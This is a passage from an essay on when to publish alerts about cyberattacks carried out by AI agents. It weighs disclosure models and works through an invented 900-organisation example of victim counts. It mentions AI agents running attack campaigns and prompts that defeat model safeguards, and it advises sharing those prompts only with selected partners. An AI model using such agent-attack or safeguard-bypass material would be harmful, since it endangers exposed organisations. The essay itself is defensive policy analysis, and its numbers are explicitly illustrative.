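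Secrecy has also become less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90 day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes waves of duplicate reports from researchers who find the same flaw within days of each other. If researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers can too. The article also cites a researcher who used AI tools to build an exploit for an already patched flaw in 30 minutes.

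*AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, in The Costa Rica News, reports that a cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language PHP, on 17 October 2026. The patch came out four days later, and new ways of attacking the flaws appeared within hours. Keeping the flaws secret had not prevented the first attempt, but releasing the patch probably sped up the later ones. The article also cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. Defenders who take six weeks to install a patch need a faster interim measure, such as switching off the affected feature.

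### Two models of when to publish

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to study how long a software flaw should stay secret. In the model, an authority sets a protected period before publication, and the software maker decides when to release its patch. The maker typically takes longer than is best for society, but the authority can make it work faster by shortening the period.

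The authority should shorten the period further if users can protect themselves without a patch. This applies to most agent threats, because defenders rarely have to wait for a patch. But self-protection can increase the total harm to society, because users who can protect themselves increase the harm to those who can't. This could happen in an agent campaign if the attacker moved on from protected companies to small organisations with nobody to read the alert.

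*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, and its abstract states that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws. This is probably because secrecy achieves little if attackers can easily find the flaw themselves. AI agents seem to be letting attackers search with fewer resources, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

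Both models are about software updates, and neither gives the number of days an issuer should wait before warning of an agent attack. A simple calculation makes the trade-off easier to see.

### An invented example with 900 organisations

Suppose an agent is attacking organisations of a certain kind. The issuer has told the victims it knows about, but 900 other exposed organisations have received no private notice. Each has a 1 percent chance of being hit on any day. Both numbers are invented.

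If the issuer waits 60 days, an organisation's chance of escaping is 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 55 percent. The expected number of victims is 900 × (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>), or about 408.

Now suppose the issuer publishes at once. Attackers learn from the alert, and an exposed organisation's daily chance of becoming a victim doubles to 2 percent for 10 days before returning to 1 percent. But 60 percent of the organisations act on the alert and are safe immediately. The other 360 remain exposed for the full 60 days, so the expected number of victims is 360 × (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> × 0.99<sup>50</sup>), or about 182.

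Publishing at once is the better choice if at least about 10 percent of the organisations act. If the alert raises the daily chance tenfold instead, the threshold is about 43 percent. In the Heartbleed experiment, 26.8 percent of operators began patching within eight days without a direct notice, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

The results change considerably if organisations need a week to act:

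| Effect of the alert on the daily chance, for 10 days | When organisations act | Victims if 60% act | Share that must act for publishing at once to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | At once | 182 | About 10% |
| Doubles | After 7 days | 253 | About 14% |
| Rises tenfold | At once | 284 | About 43% |
| Rises tenfold | After 7 days | 566 | Publishing at once always loses |

In the last row, about 470 organisations would be hit even if every organisation acted, because most of the damage would happen during the first week. Critics of broadcasting worry about this situation, in which attackers gain a lot from an alert and defenders are slow. It is most likely when the alert reveals how to exploit a flaw that has no patch.

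The issuer can avoid much of this risk by leaving out the details of how the exploit works. Few defenders need them to switch off the affected product. Suppose that an alert with these details raises the daily chance of an attack tenfold, and one without them only doubles it. If organisations act at once, the details are worth publishing only if they increase the share that acts from 60 percent to more than about 74 percent.

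### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is what the issuer might achieve by waiting. Suppose partners need a week to shut down the attacker's servers and accounts, and publishing before then would ruin the plan. At the original rate of 1 percent a day, about 61 organisations would be hit during that week, and none afterwards if the shutdown ends the attack. If it fails and the issuer then publishes, the total by day 60 is about 219, compared with 182 if it had published at the start. On these numbers, waiting reduces the expected number of victims if the plan has more than about a 23 percent chance of success.

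A long delay is much harder to justify. By about day 22, the attack would have hit 182 organisations, as many as it would hit in the 60 days after immediate publication. After that, even a completely successful shutdown would not make up for the wait.

The example also favours waiting in one respect, because it excludes attacks after day 60. An issuer that publishes then may still cause a burst of attacks, so waiting might only postpone the burst.

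Other omitted factors favour waiting. Organisations that act may still be vulnerable. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) warns that a repair that stops the original exploit may fail against a later one. Copying may put organisations outside the original 900 at risk. A mistaken alert could also lead hundreds of organisations to disrupt their own services unnecessarily.

The daily chance also wouldn't be the same for everyone. An agent might attack the easiest targets first or hit all 900 in four days, and a break-in at a hospital could do far more harm than one at a small shop. The example can help show which assumptions matter most, but an issuer shouldn't treat its thresholds as real estimates.

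### What to publish and what to hold back

An issuer can usually publish the protective steps, the dates, the attacker's addresses and a general description of the agent's behaviour immediately, because other attackers learn little from them. Working attack code and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards should go only to selected partners, because they are easy to copy and few defenders need them.

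The issuer can withhold details of an unpatched flaw until there is a patch, but should name the product within a week, which is how long OpenAI took to name Artifactory. If there is still no patch by then, the issuer should also tell users how to disable or isolate the product, but still withhold the exact location of the flaw. If users can already protect themselves this way, the issuer should name the product on the first day.

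Holding back the whole alert is justified only when publishing it would spoil a specific plan to stop the attacker. The seven-day limit suggested for private sharing fits the invented example, in which a week's delay can be worthwhile but a delay of more than about three weeks can't. If no such plan is under way, the possibility that attackers will read the alert is a reason to word it carefully, but not to delay it.
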